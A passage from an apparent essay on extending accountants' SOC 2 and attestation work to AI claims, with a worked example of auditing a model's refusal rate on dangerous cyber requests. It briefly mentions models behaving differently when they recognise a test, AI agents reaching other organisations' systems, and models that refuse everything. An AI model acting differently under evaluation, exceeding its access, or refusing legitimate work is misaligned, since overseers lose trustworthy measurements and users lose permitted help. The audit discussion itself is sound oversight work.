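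AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This answer is reasonable for Pennant's refunds, where the loss is easy to price and insure, but weaker for a cyberattack on strangers, because an insurer pays only for the losses its policies cover.

Another concern is that AIUC, by Schellman's account, helps a company find and fix gaps and then tests the result. Schellman says the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. It also says that it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, but AIUC does both. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, among AIUC's early investors, which would be worth disclosing to buyers if Anthropic ever sought a certificate.

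Readers of a combined report would need to see who signed which conclusion. Bramwell calls the joint offering an "assurance certification", although the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki says SOC 2 is not a certification. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that assurance and certification should not be treated as synonyms. An accountant's opinion that Pennant's access controls worked would not cover AIUC's test results just because both were in one document.

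### A separate examination of one claim

The AICPA's attestation standards let accountants examine many subjects besides controls. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes the standards as having three layers. The first, AT-C 105, applies to every engagement. The second depends on the kind of work, and the third adds rules for certain subjects, such as compliance with laws. The third layer has no section on AI, but an accountant can examine AI claims under the first two if suitable criteria exist.

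The second layer determines how much the accountant can say:

- **Assertion-based examination (AT-C 205).** The provider measures its model and states the result. The accountant gives an opinion on that statement, with reasonable assurance.
- **Direct examination (AT-C 206).** The accountant measures the model against the criteria and gives an opinion on the outcome.
- **Review (AT-C 210).** The accountant does less work and gives limited assurance, typically by reporting whether anything came up that would require a change to the statement.
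- **Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215).** The accountant carries out specified steps, such as sending 500 requests to a model, and reports what happened without an opinion.

Accountants could start examining AI claims under the general standards and get specific rules later. Assurance over sustainability reporting began this way. A Center for Audit Quality analysis cited in the Journal of Accountancy found that 73 percent of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information for 2023 obtained outside assurance over at least part of it. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board did not propose sections dedicated to the subject until February 2026.

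The same proposals would revise the general standards for engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* notes that the proposals don't change the trust services criteria.

Accounting firms already sell AI assurance. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* describes a KPMG service that gives formal assurance over AI systems against defined frameworks. The frameworks it names, including SOC and FedRAMP, mainly concern security and other controls, and they don't show that KPMG or any other firm has signed an opinion on how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

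### An example: "The model refuses dangerous cyber requests"

Developers already measure refusals, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. An accountant can examine such a figure only if the developer specifies many details that the figure leaves out.

Suppose Halyard, an invented developer, wants an opinion on the claim that its model refuses dangerous cyber requests. As written, the claim is impossible to examine, because it covers every request anyone could make and doesn't define "dangerous". Halyard could narrow it like this:

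| Element | What Halyard specifies |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1, as customers reach it through the API, with the standard safety filters on |
| Subject | Requests for help in attacking systems that the user has no permission to enter |
| Test set | 3,000 requests that the accountant picks at random from a pool of 40,000, including known jailbreaks |
| Failure | An answer that gives usable help, judged under a written grading guide |
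| Threshold | A failure rate below 1 percent for the whole pool, with 95 percent confidence |
| Date | March 1 to 5, 2027 |
| Changes that call for a new test | A new model version, different filters or different routing of requests |

AIUC recommends that an assurance record identify several of the same things, including the exact configuration, the version of the criteria, the test date and the events that trigger a reassessment.

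The accountant would check that the tested version was the one customers used, draw the sample after Halyard had finalized the model, and watch the test or run it again. A cybersecurity specialist would regrade some of the answers. The accountant would also compare the number of requests sent with the number of results, in case Halyard had left out unfavorable ones.

Suppose the model fails on 18 of the 3,000 requests, or 0.6 percent. Because the sample was random, the accountant can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate for the whole pool is at most about 0.9 percent. That meets Halyard's threshold, so the accountant could give an opinion that Halyard's statement is correct in all material respects.

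**Grading.** If graders counted 21 failures among the 3,000 answers instead of 18, the upper estimate would exceed 1 percent and Halyard would miss its threshold. Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Two qualified specialists who disagreed about three answers could reach opposite conclusions about whether Halyard passed. The grading guide might therefore need a trial with several specialists before it could serve as a criterion.

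The opinion would cover only the 40,000 requests in the pool. Attackers will think of others, and they can split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. A larger sample from the same pool would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't address either problem.

Readers need access to the criteria to understand an opinion. But if Halyard published all the test requests, its engineers could train the next model to refuse exactly those, and attackers could study the jailbreaks that worked. Halyard could instead publish the grading guide and a breakdown of the request pool by topic, and keep the requests secret. Readers would then have to trust the accountant's judgement that the pool was fair.

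A model that refused everything would pass with a perfect score, so Halyard would also need a measure of overrefusal, for instance that the model helps with at least 95 percent of legitimate security questions. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other, and how to balance them is a policy judgement.

If people sent the model a million dangerous requests a year and it failed on 1 percent of them, it would help with 10,000. The accountant could confirm that Halyard stayed below the 1 percent threshold but could not say whether that threshold was safe enough. AIUC leaves that decision to the organization that uses the system.

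**Later changes.** If Halyard loosened a filter on March 20, the opinion would still be accurate for the first week of March but might be wrong for every customer afterwards. To address this through an ordinary SOC 2 report, Halyard could adopt a control that requires staff to repeat the test before every change to the model or its filters, and its SOC 2 auditor could check over the year whether they did. Customers would then have an accountant's opinion on one test result and evidence that Halyard repeated the test before later changes.

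The model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently from usual, as Anthropic's models sometimes appear to do. Careful sampling doesn't solve that problem, and an accountant would probably have to disclose it as a limitation of the result.

### The case for extension

Supporters of adding AI claims say there is demand for them. Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI* quotes Robertson of CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, as seeing "growing demand from major players for the same level of assurance around AI" that they get from SOC reports. Buyers had another reason to ask for this assurance after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached other organizations' systems. A CFO Dive article cites those incidents, and in it Tahirkheli argues that finance chiefs need confidence that agents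 operate within clear boundaries.

A second argument is that developers already show auditors confidential records for SOC 2, under rules about independence and evidence, and could show them test results under the same rules. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, AI developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. In 2025, CPA Canada and the AICPA published a joint paper on accountants' role in building trust in AI. CPA Canada's announcement, *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), describes accountants as uniquely positioned to close the trust gap.

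These organizations represent people who would do the work, so their estimates of demand and of accountants' suitability deserve some caution. The argument about access is stronger because it doesn't depend on accountants being experts in AI. An accountant who only confirmed that a developer had reported all its test runs, including those with bad results, would still tell readers something they can't learn from a system card alone.

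Companies could add some AI claims to a SOC 2 examination now, without waiting for the AICPA's new criteria. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the accounting firm Baker Tilly, suggests using the existing processing integrity category for controls that monitor a model's accuracy and drift (gradual change in its performance). This approach suits narrow tasks such as reading invoices.

### The case against

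*New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), warns that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. The new standard, ISO/IEC 42006, helps with audits of how an organization manages AI, but the article cautions against treating it as a standard for every kind of AI audit. In the Halyard example, a dispute over three answers could reverse the result, and there are no accepted rules for settling it.

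This objection applies to some claims more than others. An accountant can determine from payment records whether Pennant's chatbot issued a refund above its limit. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether a model "deceives" its users, and an accountant should probably decline to examine that claim until they do.

**Auditors' competence.** KPMG lists the engagement team's competence among the points to consider when AI is relevant to a SOC examination. An accountant who tests access controls may not be able to judge whether a model's answer would help someone break into a power station. Firms can hire specialists, as they do when an audit depends on the value of a mine or a pension fund, but the accountant who signs the report still has to understand the specialist's work well enough to challenge it.

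Hurried work is also a problem in ordinary SOC 2 examinations. Firms that copy their tests from one client to the next would be poorly suited to examining a new model every few months. The AIUC arrangement avoids part of the problem by giving the technical tests to a specialist company, but it creates the conflicts that Zeltser describes.

Zeltser expects new certifications to earn credibility through years of scrutiny, and AIUC-1 is at the start of that process. AIUC, despite its commercial interest, warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If hundreds of banks accepted the same certificate and its tests missed a weakness, all of them could be exposed at once.

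Many buyers already record "SOC 2" as a yes-or-no answer in a supplier questionnaire, and a combined report could lead them to record "AI safety" in the same way. The accountant could reduce this risk by putting the model version, test dates, threshold and failure rate beside the opinion. Buyers would also have to copy those details into their own records, because a later reader who sees only "passed" can't tell that the test covered, for example, version 4.1 for five days in March.
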